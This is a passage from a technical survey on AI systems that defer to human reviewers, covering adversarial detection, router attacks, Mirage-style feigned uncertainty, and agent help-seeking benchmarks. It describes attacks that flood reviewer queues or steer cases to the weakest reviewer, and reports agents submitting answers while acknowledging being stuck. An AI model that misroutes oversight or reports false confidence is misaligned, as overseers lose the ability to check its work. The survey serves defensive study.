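It might seem easier to notice that someone has altered a picture than to classify the altered picture correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference is small. Suppose a detector either labels a picture or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε of the original, either gives the right label or rejects it. Anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects anything and correctly labels every version within ε/2:

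1. Run the detector on the altered picture. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the picture, search all the pictures within ε/2 of the altered one until the detector accepts one, and use that picture's label.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original, which is within ε/2 of the altered picture. The search may find a different picture first, but that one is also within ε/2 of the altered picture. It is therefore within ε of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

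The search would take far too long to be practical with a neural network, but it requires no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. The theorem is therefore a useful check on published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. One detector's reported accuracy of 75% against alterations of a certain size implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that size, where the best known classifier had 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks not adapted to the detector, and later attacks completely defeated many of them.

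The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any picture within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. Being able to abstain therefore roughly doubles the size of the alterations a system can withstand. Defences with mathematically proven robustness fit this pattern. One such classifier was correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 pictures for all alterations up to a given size, and one such detector reached 37% for alterations up to twice that size.

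None of this makes robust detection impossible, since people seem able to do it. The proof also requires a proper measure of distance between pictures, and Tramèr could not extend it to attacks that cover part of a picture with a patch. The definition of success is also too generous for a system with a human reviewer, because it counts every rejection of an altered picture as a success, even if the attacker's aim was to fill the reviewer's queue.

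### Arbitrary inputs in a batch

Goldwasser and colleagues let the adversary replace any number of test inputs with anything at all, so their setting covers big changes such as a large coloured rectangle. In return, they make two strong assumptions. The correct answers must follow a fixed rule from a known class with VC dimension d, and the learner must see the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before it answers any.

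The *Rejectron* algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier on n labelled examples. It then looks for another rule in the class that also fits those examples but disagrees with the classifier on many of the n test inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such rule disagrees with the classifier on more than a small share of the test inputs.

The true rule is one of the candidates in this search, so if the classifier were wrong on more than that small share, the true rule would disagree with it there and the search would continue. The algorithm rejects few unaltered inputs, because they come from the same source as the labelled examples, which it never rejects. Looking at the whole batch also helps detect repetition, since a thousand near-copies of one misread letter can look normal one by one but suspicious as a group.

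With high probability, the error rate and the share of unaltered inputs that the algorithm rejects are each at most about

√(2d · log₂(2n) / n)

If d is 10, this is 17% for 10,000 examples and 2% for a million. Even 2% would be high for the company, where only 0.1% of actions are harmful. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no algorithm can achieve a rate better than √(d/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Halving the rate therefore takes about four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many without an adversary.

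The total number of rejections can be as high as the number of inputs the adversary changed, plus the unaltered ones rejected by mistake. An adversary who replaced 3,000 of the company's 10,000 daily actions could cause at least 3,000 queries. The batch requirement also rules out many uses. A wildlife classifier can wait for the day's pictures, but an agent usually can't wait until evening to find out whether it may delete a file.

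### Inputs that arrive one at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that answers or abstains on each input as it arrives, and then sees the correct answer. Clean inputs come from a fixed distribution, but at any step an adversary can insert an input of its choice instead. The correct answers follow a fixed rule, even for inserted inputs.

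If an action is harmful when its score is above an unknown cutoff, the learner can limit its abstentions to scores between the known harmless and known harmful ones, much as the hull-based classifier does. It never makes a mistake, and over a million steps it abstains on at most about 28 clean inputs on average. The adversary can choose inputs in this gap at every step, but this only causes more abstentions.

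For more complex rules, abstaining whenever there is doubt can take too many queries. Goel and colleagues' general algorithm therefore estimates how much uncertainty would remain after each of the two possible answers. It abstains if both would leave at least 60% of the current uncertainty. Otherwise, it gives the answer that would leave more. If that answer is wrong, the correction removes at least 40% of the uncertainty, so the learner can't make many such mistakes.

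On average, this algorithm makes at most d² log T errors in T steps and abstains on at most 6d clean inputs. If d is 10 and T is a million, these bounds are about 1,400 errors and 60 abstentions. But the algorithm requires the exact distribution of clean inputs, which is rarely available.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, removed this assumption for adversaries who fix their inputs in advance. At one setting, their bounds on errors and clean abstentions both grow as T^(3/4), apart from other factors, where T is the number of steps. Over a million steps, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, but a logarithmic factor of about 80 raises the bound on abstentions above a million, so it guarantees nothing. They also proved that, even for a class with a VC dimension of 1, there are cases where any learner must expect at least 31 errors or 500 clean abstentions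 in a million steps. Someone probing a real system would adapt to its responses. Their algorithm can handle such an adversary for some classes, including linear classifiers, but it is not known whether any algorithm can do so for every class of finite VC dimension.

None of these bounds count abstentions on inserted inputs, so a learner could abstain on only 60 clean inputs and still send a reviewer 100,000 queries about the adversary's. The operator may be able to avoid these queries by automatically refusing any input on which the learner abstains, because Goel and colleagues' general algorithm keeps its guarantee even if it never learns the right answer for those inputs. The adversary would then mostly get its own requests refused. This works less well if the adversary can make other people's harmless requests look new, since the system would refuse those too.

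### Steering cases to the weakest reviewer

A system that learns to defer among several reviewers has a router, a program that decides who handles each case. In a two-stage system, designers train the model first, then train the router with the model fixed. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studied small changes to an input that mislead the router. An attacker might want the case sent to any poorly suited decider, or to a particular one, such as a business partner who receives a fee for each query.

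They tested this on CIFAR-100 with a model and three simulated experts. Each expert was right 94% of the time on its own categories, and the third had only a few. The table gives the whole system's accuracy in per cent, with ordinary training and with their robust method, *SARD*.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8 | 67.0 |
| Send cases to any poor choice | 17.2 | 49.8 |
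| Send cases to expert 1 | 54.4 | 62.4 |
| Send cases to expert 2 | 45.4 | 62.1 |
| Send cases to expert 3, the weakest | 13.4 | 64.8 |

*SARD* penalises the router during training if a small change to an input can greatly alter the router's preferences among the deciders. This robust training lowers accuracy by 5.8 percentage points when nobody attacks. If all errors count equally, it reduces total errors under the attack on the weakest expert only when the attacker alters more than about 10% of the cases. The loss was smaller in an object-detection test, where the score without an attack fell from 44.4 to 43.9. Under the attack that sends cases to any poor choice, the score was 39.0 with robust training and 9.7 without it.

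Montreuil and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, minimising *SARD*'s training objective brings the router close to the best possible one under attack. This supports the training method but doesn't guarantee a limit on the damage an attacker can do to a particular trained router. The analysis also assumes that the attacker's changes to an input don't affect the deciders' own answers, and the simulated experts are equally accurate however many cases they receive.

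*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) contrasts these systems with one-stage systems, which train the model and the deferral rule together. Robustness research has since extended to one-stage systems, and *A Query Is Not a Commitment* cites one such paper.

### An operator that feigns uncertainty

The operator of a system can also be the adversary. Rabanser and colleagues describe a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to give their applications artificially low confidence scores, which sends them to a slow and demanding review. Some applicants give up, and regulators see few outright rejections.

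Rabanser and colleagues showed that this is feasible with a training method they call *Mirage*. It trains the model as usual except on the chosen group, where the model learns to give the correct answer only slightly more probability than the other answers. In a test on loan data, the group was applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan. The model's accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the manipulation and 93.7% after it, so an accuracy audit would not have detected it.

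The manipulation shows up in the model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 answers with 60% confidence, about 600 are right. A model manipulated to seem uncertain is right much more often than its confidence implies. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose that an auditor run the model on reference cases, group the answers by confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy.

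The lender may not want to reveal its model, but it could report false confidence scores if the auditor simply trusted it. The proposed check, *Confidential Guardian*, uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender first commits to a model so that it can't substitute another one later. It then proves that this model produced the confidence scores and that the calibration error in every group is below a public limit. The proof has to cover calibration because a manipulated model really does compute low confidence, so its scores would pass a check that they were genuine.

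For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case, or about seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For a larger image model, it would take an estimated 333 seconds per picture, or almost four days for 1,000. Poor calibration can also have innocent causes, so a failed check is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish fraud.

The check works only if the reference cases include enough people from the affected group. That group made up 2.2% of the loan data, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 22 of its members. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the group from the reference data, the manipulation became harder to detect. An auditor who doesn't know which group to look for could miss the manipulation. The proof covers only the model's confidence, so a lender that hasn't manipulated that confidence could still make the human review needlessly difficult.

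## Tests of agents that can call a simulated expert

An agent that acts over many steps has to ask for help before it makes a mistake, because asking afterwards may be useless. Researchers test this with games, robots and programming tasks in which the agent can call an expert at any step. The expert is usually another program, which makes it practical to run thousands of trials. In several of these tests, agents that asked based on their own uncertainty did no better than agents that asked at random.

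### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In the training levels the coin is always at the far right, so an agent can earn the full reward by heading right without learning anything about coins. When the coin is in the middle of the level instead, the agent jumps over it and continues to the wall. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that the agent has learned a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

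Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could fix this. They trained one agent on the ordinary levels and another, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with a moved coin. At each step it could act alone or query the expert, which then chose the action for that step. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and any other outcome earned nothing. Queries carried no penalty, but they compared triggers at the same query rate.

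Five triggers used the agent's scores for its possible next actions. Four made the agent ask when one score was low: the highest probability, the highest logit, the probability of the action it had picked, or the logit of that action. The fifth made it ask when the probabilities were widely spread across actions. The thresholds came from the training levels. A threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence in those levels made the agent ask on about 20% of steps in the new levels. With each of the five triggers, the agent did better than it did unaided, even at low query rates, and no trigger was significantly better than the others.

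However, the agent rarely asked for help when it reached the coin. It mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin and the level had not ended. Trinh and colleagues therefore tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns to map familiar inputs into the smallest possible sphere and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. Deep SVDD barely beat the uncertainty triggers when they gave it the screen image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better with the agent's features, but the timing of its queries still seemed unrelated to the coin.

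An agent that asked with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what was on the screen, significantly outperformed all five uncertainty triggers at the same query rates and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that it did well because it asked early. Suppose a level takes 100 steps, the coin is halfway along, and the agent makes ten queries. An agent that asks at random makes about five of them before the coin, while one that asks only at the wall makes none before it.

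### Why the agent did not notice the coin

To see how good a trigger could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two more on the levels with the moved coin, with the expert present. Designers normally can't do this because they don't have the test conditions in advance. Both triggers did far better than asking at random, and the agent and expert together outscored the expert playing alone.

The trigger that received the screen image called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The trigger that received only the agent's features called the expert less often when the coin was present (6.1% of steps) than when it was absent (13.4%). Most of its calls came near ledges. The coin was often on a ledge, so letting the expert decide how to jump there was a good strategy for an agent that had not learned what a coin was.

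Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from where a trained trigger called the expert, but the conclusion would explain why the ordinary triggers failed. An agent can't become uncertain about an object its internal state doesn't represent, and a novelty detector that reads this state can't pick it up either. The theorems by Plaut and colleagues, from the same group, require a measure of distance that reflects danger, but for this agent, a screen with a coin and the same screen without one are nearly the same input.

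The ledges also show that a good trigger doesn't have to detect novelty. The ledges were familiar from training, but asking there still helped because the expert's jump often differed from the agent's in a way that mattered. Asking for that reason is closer to learning to defer than to novelty detection.

### Nineteen environments

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the comparison to 19 environments with a benchmark called YRC-Bench, for "yield and request control". The benchmark has 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent trains on one version of each task and is tested on a harder or altered one, such as a larger maze or blocks in new colours. They evaluated more than 2,600 policies for calling the expert, produced by 23 methods.

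Each query deducts a share α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and α is 0.5, the agent loses 0.05 points per query. An agent that called the expert at every step would then keep about 5 of the 10 points, or none if α were 1. Because users differ in how much they value the expert's time, the final score combines results for several values of α.

No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Triggers based on logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, whereas Deep SVDD did better in the CoinRun study. This is weak evidence against novelty detection in general, because Danesh and colleagues ran Deep SVDD at its default settings. Their appendix also describes Deep SVDD as calling the expert when the anomaly score is low, while the main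 text describes it as calling when the score is high. The appendix is probably a slip, but the comparison would mean little if the code did the same.

Danesh and colleagues then replaced the candidate triggers with ones trained by reinforcement learning in the test environment, with the real expert. This gave large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. In a box-packing robot task, even the weakest trigger trained this way scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best ordinary one, and the gap was wider in the other four robot tasks. They conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule. But some of the gain presumably came from practice in the test environment, which a more complex rule alone would not provide.

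In 15 of the 19 environments, triggers trained this way did better when given the raw observations than when given only the agent's internal state or action probabilities. This fits the case of the missing coin. Simple triggers came close to the best possible score in three environments, including a maze with lava, where the dangerous steps were also the ones the agent was unsure about.

### Choosing a threshold before the expert arrives

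Ideally, a designer sets the trigger's threshold before paying an expert. Danesh and colleagues do this by running simulations on the training tasks, with weaker substitutes for both the expert and the agent. The trained agent replaces the expert, since it has mastered these tasks, and a weakened copy replaces the agent. In the mazes and games, this copy has had about half the training. The designer tries a range of thresholds with this pair and keeps the one with the best score.

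Methods tuned in this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments. In the other five, the best performers were presumably fixed rules, such as always calling the expert or tossing a coin at every step to decide whether to call. Choosing the threshold under the real test conditions instead made little difference in most environments, although it helped noticeably in CoinRun and one other game.

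The rehearsal works only if the weakened copy is about as bad at the training tasks as the real agent will be at the new ones, so the designer needs some idea of how badly the agent will do. Danesh and colleagues left out several environments where they could not get a close enough match, and found that the method performed poorly in many of them. Even a copy with the right score may make different mistakes from the real agent. For example, a half-trained copy might fall off ledges, while the fully trained agent jumps perfectly but ignores the coin.

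### KnowNo and its guarantee

A designer who has labelled examples from the place where the system will work can choose the threshold to meet a target success rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one on it. In the paper's system, *KnowNo*, a language model lists four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and KnowNo discards those below the threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

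The cutoff comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that makes no assumptions about how good the model's probabilities are. The designer collects, say, 400 example situations and labels the right option in each. For a target of 85%, the basic method ranks the examples by the probability the model gave to the right option and takes the 60th lowest as the cutoff. The right option is then at or above the cutoff in 341 of the 400 examples, or just over 85%. If the cutoff is 0.2, the robot will ask when it gives the two bowls 0.55 and 0.35, but not when it gives them 0.90 and 0.05. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter cutoff, so that the target holds with 99% confidence for any one set of examples.

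In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot's plan was right 87% of the time, and it asked for help in 67% of trials. A simpler method tuned to the same success rate asked for help in 81%. Without any help, the plans were right only 62% of the time. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, a weaker model that was biased towards options D and E, the plans still met the target, but the robot asked for help in 86% of trials.

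The guarantee requires new situations to come from the same distribution as the 400 examples, so it covers familiar ambiguity, such as two bowls on a counter, but not the unfamiliar situations that a novelty trigger is supposed to catch. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the robot perceives the scene and carries out the plan without error. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

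### Missing facts in programming tasks

Language-model agents now write software, and they may need information that only a colleague has. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries, and added three to five *blockers* to each. A blocker is a missing, ambiguous or contradictory piece of information that the agent can't resolve on its own. One task, for example, is to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick".

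The agent can question a simulated colleague, a language model with a list of the blockers and their answers. If a question is about one of the blockers, the colleague gives the answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The agent usually has to start work before it can find the blockers. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the blockers in the SQL tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description.

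The benchmark measures the quality of questions with a score called Ask-F1. Precision P is the share of questions that concern a blocker, and recall R is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. The score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, only four of which are relevant. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that asks one good question and guesses the rest has a recall of 20%, a precision of 100% and an Ask-F1 of 33%. Whether the second agent did better depends on how the burden of answering questions compares with the harm from wrong guesses. The first agent asked 49 more questions to resolve three more blockers, or about 16 per blocker, which is worthwhile if a wrong guess ruins a day's work.

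The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the answers supplied and then when it had to ask for them.

| Model | SQL, answers supplied | SQL, must ask | SQL, Ask-F1 | Software, answers supplied | Software, must ask | Software, Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 22.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 32.1 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 35.6 |
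| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 44.5 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 29.9 |

The drop is so large partly because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, it resolves all four in about 14% of attempts and has a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to Opus 4.6's result on SQL. The model's questions were therefore better than its pass rate suggests, although the pass rate matters more to a user who needs a correct query.

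Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures, and found that the model families failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom asked and worked from wrong assumptions. Gemini asked more on SQL, but its questions were often too broad, with a precision of 36%. Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of the failures classed as alignment failures.

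### Training and newer models

Training can change these habits. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At these rates, asking raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant, and a final reward equal to the share of blockers found adds to the incentive. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on SQL and 17 on software, and that the model solved more tasks. Training on either kind of task alone also improved its questions on the other. However, each test set had only 30 tasks. Every task also contained blockers, so the results don't show how often the trained model would ask someone about a task with nothing missing.

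Instructions can also have a large effect. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested commercial coding agents, which rarely asked questions under their default settings. They then added instructions saying that the agent must ask questions and would fail the task otherwise. Codex, running GPT 5.5, went from an average of 0.5 questions to 4.7, and its success rate rose from 7% to 53%. The best instructions they found for Claude Code raised its success rate only from 3% to 15%.

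Newer models do much better. In December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* had Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and GPT 6 Astra at 65.3, compared with 38.3 for Opus 4.6. The scores are unlabelled but consistent with the percentage of the 300 tasks solved. The runs may differ from those in the original paper, where Opus 4.6 averaged 24% over the two kinds of task. Top models could solve about 85% of the original tasks when given full information, so the best models have closed most of the gap. However, a pass rate doesn't penalise wasted questions, and these models may have reached their scores partly by asking many more questions.

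Other benchmarks give developers little reason to train this skill. *HiL-Bench* was a response to tests that score a lucky guess as highly as asking a question. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) found that BFCL, a public leaderboard for software tool use, already contains pairs of tasks, one where the agent should act and one where it should hold back, but never scores that choice.

### Missed support

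A missing fact is only one reason to call for help. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, propose a more general measure, the *missed-support error*, which is the share of cases in which the agent acted alone out of all those where help would have materially improved the result. Cases that both the agent and its helper would get wrong do not count, because a query would not have improved the result. They prove that an agent can keep this error below a limit with the fewest queries by asking when the probability that help would improve the result is above a threshold.

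The agent can only find out whether help would have mattered by asking for it, so their algorithm, like that of Gibbs and colleagues, makes some queries at random. When a case is below the threshold, it still asks with a small probability μ. If one of these random queries proves useful, the algorithm lowers the threshold. Every query also helps train the score that predicts where help is valuable.

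The error approaches the chosen limit whatever the data look like, but slowly. With μ at 10%, the main term in the bound still allows the error to exceed the limit by 59 percentage points after 1,000 cases in which help would have mattered, and by 6 points after 100,000. The company in the earlier example has ten harmful actions a day, so it would need 27 years to collect 100,000 such cases.

In practice the algorithm got close to its targets much sooner. Kiyani and colleagues tested it with three language models on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics. They first let each model decide when to query the expert, then set the algorithm's limit to the model's missed-support error. With a score learned from the text of the task, the algorithm needed fewer queries than the model's own judgement in all 12 combinations of model and task. It sometimes needed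 many more when the score was the model's stated confidence. The three models, which include GPT-4o-mini, are old by now, so the advantage over a current model's judgement may be smaller.

### What a simulated expert leaves out

A game can pause while the simulated expert chooses a move, but a robot arm or a car may not be able to. In CoinRun the expert takes over for one step at a time, so a person in that role would have to look up, work out what was happening and press a key, perhaps dozens of times in a level. Trinh and colleagues therefore suggest longer handovers. YRC-Bench assigns the same cost to every query in an environment, and Danesh and colleagues note that real costs vary with time and context. A question at three in the morning is more of a burden than one in office hours, and a second question about the same file takes less effort to answer than the first.

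Simulated experts are also more reliable than people. If the person in KnowNo's kitchen tests picked the wrong option in one query out of ten, the share of correct plans could fall from 87% to about 80%, below the 85% the method guarantees. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench answers the fiftieth question as reliably as the first, and the 49 earlier questions only lower the agent's Ask-F1.

Real questions can also need more than a stock reply. *DelegationBench* (2026) examined 227 cases in which an agent had stopped to ask before acting. In 120, the agent asked only for permission, and a plain approval resolved 97.5% of these. In the other 107, it offered alternatives, asked about timing or combined requests for permission and information. A simulated reviewer that could only approve would have left much of what the agent asked in these cases unanswered.

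Random asking may succeed mainly because the simulated expert never gets bored. If the company replaced its trigger with 200 random queries a day, the reviewer would see one harmful action every five days, among about a thousand harmless ones. A simulated expert would still recognise it, but a person who had just approved several hundred routine actions might not.

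## Learned deferral and simulated reviewers who tire

A rule that learns to defer needs past cases with both the correct answer and the reviewer's decision. Most such rules treat the reviewer as equally reliable all day. A few recent ones simulate a reviewer who tires. In one simulation, asking about every case let more harm through than asking about two thirds of them.

### Training on the reviewer's mistakes

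Let h(x) be the model's answer to an input x, m the reviewer's answer and y the correct one. Let r(x) equal 1 if the system hands the case to the reviewer and 0 if it decides alone. The learning-to-defer loss is the error rate of the human and the machine together:

loss = E[(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y}]

Here 1{...} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Designers can add a penalty for each query. If that penalty is the same for every case and replaces the term for the reviewer's errors, the best rule is Chow's rule.

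A neural network can't learn from this loss directly. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. But if the network scores answering at 0.62 and deferring at 0.58, a small step changes the scores but not the decision, so the number of errors stays the same and doesn't show which direction would lower the loss.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore proposed a surrogate, a smooth loss that leads to the same decisions. The network treats "defer" as one more possible answer and assigns a probability p to each. The loss on one training case is

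surrogate = −log p(y) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer)

The first term falls as the correct answer becomes more probable. The second falls as deferral becomes more probable, but it counts only if the reviewer was right.

Suppose the company's agent often deletes shared files and often changes firewall rules. The records hold 100 actions of each kind, of which 70 were harmless, and the model can't tell the harmful ones apart. The reviewer was right about 90 of the deletions but only 50 of the firewall changes. In effect, each record casts one vote for the correct answer and another for "defer" if the reviewer was right. The surrogate is lowest when each probability equals its share of the votes:

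| Kind of action | Votes: harmless, harmful, defer | p(harmless) | p(harmful) | p(defer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File deletion | 70, 30, 90 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.47 |
| Firewall change | 70, 30, 50 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The system takes the most probable option, so it defers the deletions and decides the firewall changes itself. That leaves 40 errors, 10 on the deletions and 30 on the firewall changes, compared with 60 if it deferred everything or nothing. A novelty trigger couldn't separate the two kinds of action because both are familiar, and a confidence threshold couldn't because the model's confidence is 70% in both cases.

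Mozannar and Sontag proved that the surrogate leads to the best decisions if the network can represent any function. Real networks are more limited. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) offers a surrogate with a guarantee for limited networks, but the guarantee holds only if some network of that type would make the whole system error-free.

The reviewer may also know things that the model's inputs leave out. The network can't learn those facts, but it can learn which kinds of case the reviewer tends to get right. Unlike Franc and Paplham's regret rule, the network will therefore defer a case that can't be predicted from the model's inputs if the reviewer has a good record on similar ones.

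In one test, Mozannar and Sontag used pictures from CIFAR-10 and a simulated reviewer who erred as often as an average crowdworker. The reviewer alone was right 95.2% of the time. Their method was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.1% for a method that estimates the model's and the reviewer's confidence separately. But it deferred 48% of the pictures to the reviewer instead of 21%, or about 23 extra queries for each error avoided. Those queries aren't worth making if an error is less than 23 times as bad as a query, and the loss function in this test had no penalty for queries.

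### Inputs without recorded decisions

Suppose the agent starts to use a new backup tool. The log has no records of it, so training doesn't constrain the probability of deferral for its commands. If they resemble firewall changes, the system will decide them alone. The same gap exists for any kind of action that the company's trigger doesn't flag, because the log covers only the 208 actions a day that it does.

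In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared two learned deferral rules with five uncertainty triggers on about 101,000 photographs of the back of the eye. About 3% of the photographs showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. When the researchers added noise to the test pictures, one learned rule consistently deferred pictures that the model would have classified correctly and kept ones that the model got wrong. It had also learned to defer mostly pictures with glaucoma, whether or not the model could classify them correctly. The other rule sometimes deferred fewer pictures when the researchers lowered the penalty for deferring.

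The best uncertainty trigger kept working on the noisy pictures, though another did badly even on clean ones. All the models classified photographs from an unfamiliar camera so poorly that the researchers did not compare deferral on them. The study trained its learned rules with a fixed penalty for deferral instead of a reviewer's actual answers. The result is therefore evidence that learned rules transfer badly to altered inputs, but it doesn't measure how badly an estimate of a reviewer's skill transfers.

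To fill the gaps in the records, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, trained a network to predict which pictures each expert would get right, using as few as 20 labelled pictures per expert. They then trained the deferral rule on these predictions, and its accuracy soon approached that of a rule trained on the experts' real answers. Their ten simulated experts were perfect on most categories and always wrong on the rest, a pattern that is easy to infer from a few examples. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) avoids training a deferral rule by using conformal prediction, the method behind KnowNo. Neither approach gives evidence of how well a person would judge a kind of case that no one has yet seen.

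### A limited number of reviews

If one reviewer is better than the model and all the other reviewers on every case, the rules above will send that person everything. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with *DeCCaF*, which estimates the probability that each reviewer would be right about each case. It then assigns a whole batch at once to maximize the expected number of correct decisions without exceeding anyone's quota. In training, the system gives more weight to cases where an error would be more serious.

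For example, suppose two reviewers can each take one of two cases. The stronger reviewer has a 95% chance of being right about the first case and 90% about the second, and the weaker has 90% and 60%. Giving the first case to whoever is better at it leaves the second to the weaker reviewer, for an expected 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the two gives 1.80. With hundreds of cases, there are too many possible assignments to check one by one, so DeCCaF uses a general-purpose solver with a time limit.

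Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on fraud alerts from a synthetic set of a million bank account applications, with teams of nine simulated analysts. The training records contained only one analyst's decision per alert, which is closer to real records than the full set of opinions that many methods require. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The nine analysts and the model each received about a tenth of the alerts, so the simulated analysts decided about 90% of them. The test therefore measures how well DeCCaF divides work among people, and provides little evidence about systems that rarely ask a human.

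Alves and colleagues also object to training the model and the deferral rule together. Mozannar and Sontag favour joint training because the model can then specialise in the cases it will keep. In a simulation with simple linear models, their method was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training. But a model trained this way is weakest on the cases it would normally defer, so it will do badly if the reviewers are ill or busy and it has to decide those cases itself.

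A quota prevents overload only if someone sets it correctly. DeCCaF's analysts are as accurate on the last alert in their quota as on the first.

### A reviewer who warms up and then tires

*FALCON*, a system introduced by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, drops that assumption. Its simulated reviewer improves during a short warm-up and then gets worse. Let ρ be the number of cases the reviewer has handled in a session of L cases. During the warm-up, which lasts for aL reviews, accuracy is

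w(ρ) = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) · (ρ / aL)²

After that, it is

w(ρ) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + e^(k(ρ − bL)))

The reviewer's accuracy starts at w₀, rises to w_peak and then falls towards w_base. The decline is fastest after bL reviews, and k sets how abrupt it is. In one of the paper's examples, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and then falls towards 70%. In a session of 200 cases, this reviewer would peak after 10 reviews and still be 98% accurate after 50, but would fall to 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

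Each query now makes the reviewer less accurate on later cases, an effect that an ordinary deferral rule ignores. FALCON bases each decision on the current input and on ρ, a running count of queries. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct decision by the model or the reviewer, so it can learn to save the reviewer for cases where help will matter more.

The designer also sets a minimum and maximum query rate. For a coverage of about 40%, the rate must stay between 55% and 65%. During training, a penalty on queries grows whenever the average rate is above this range, and a second penalty grows whenever it is below.

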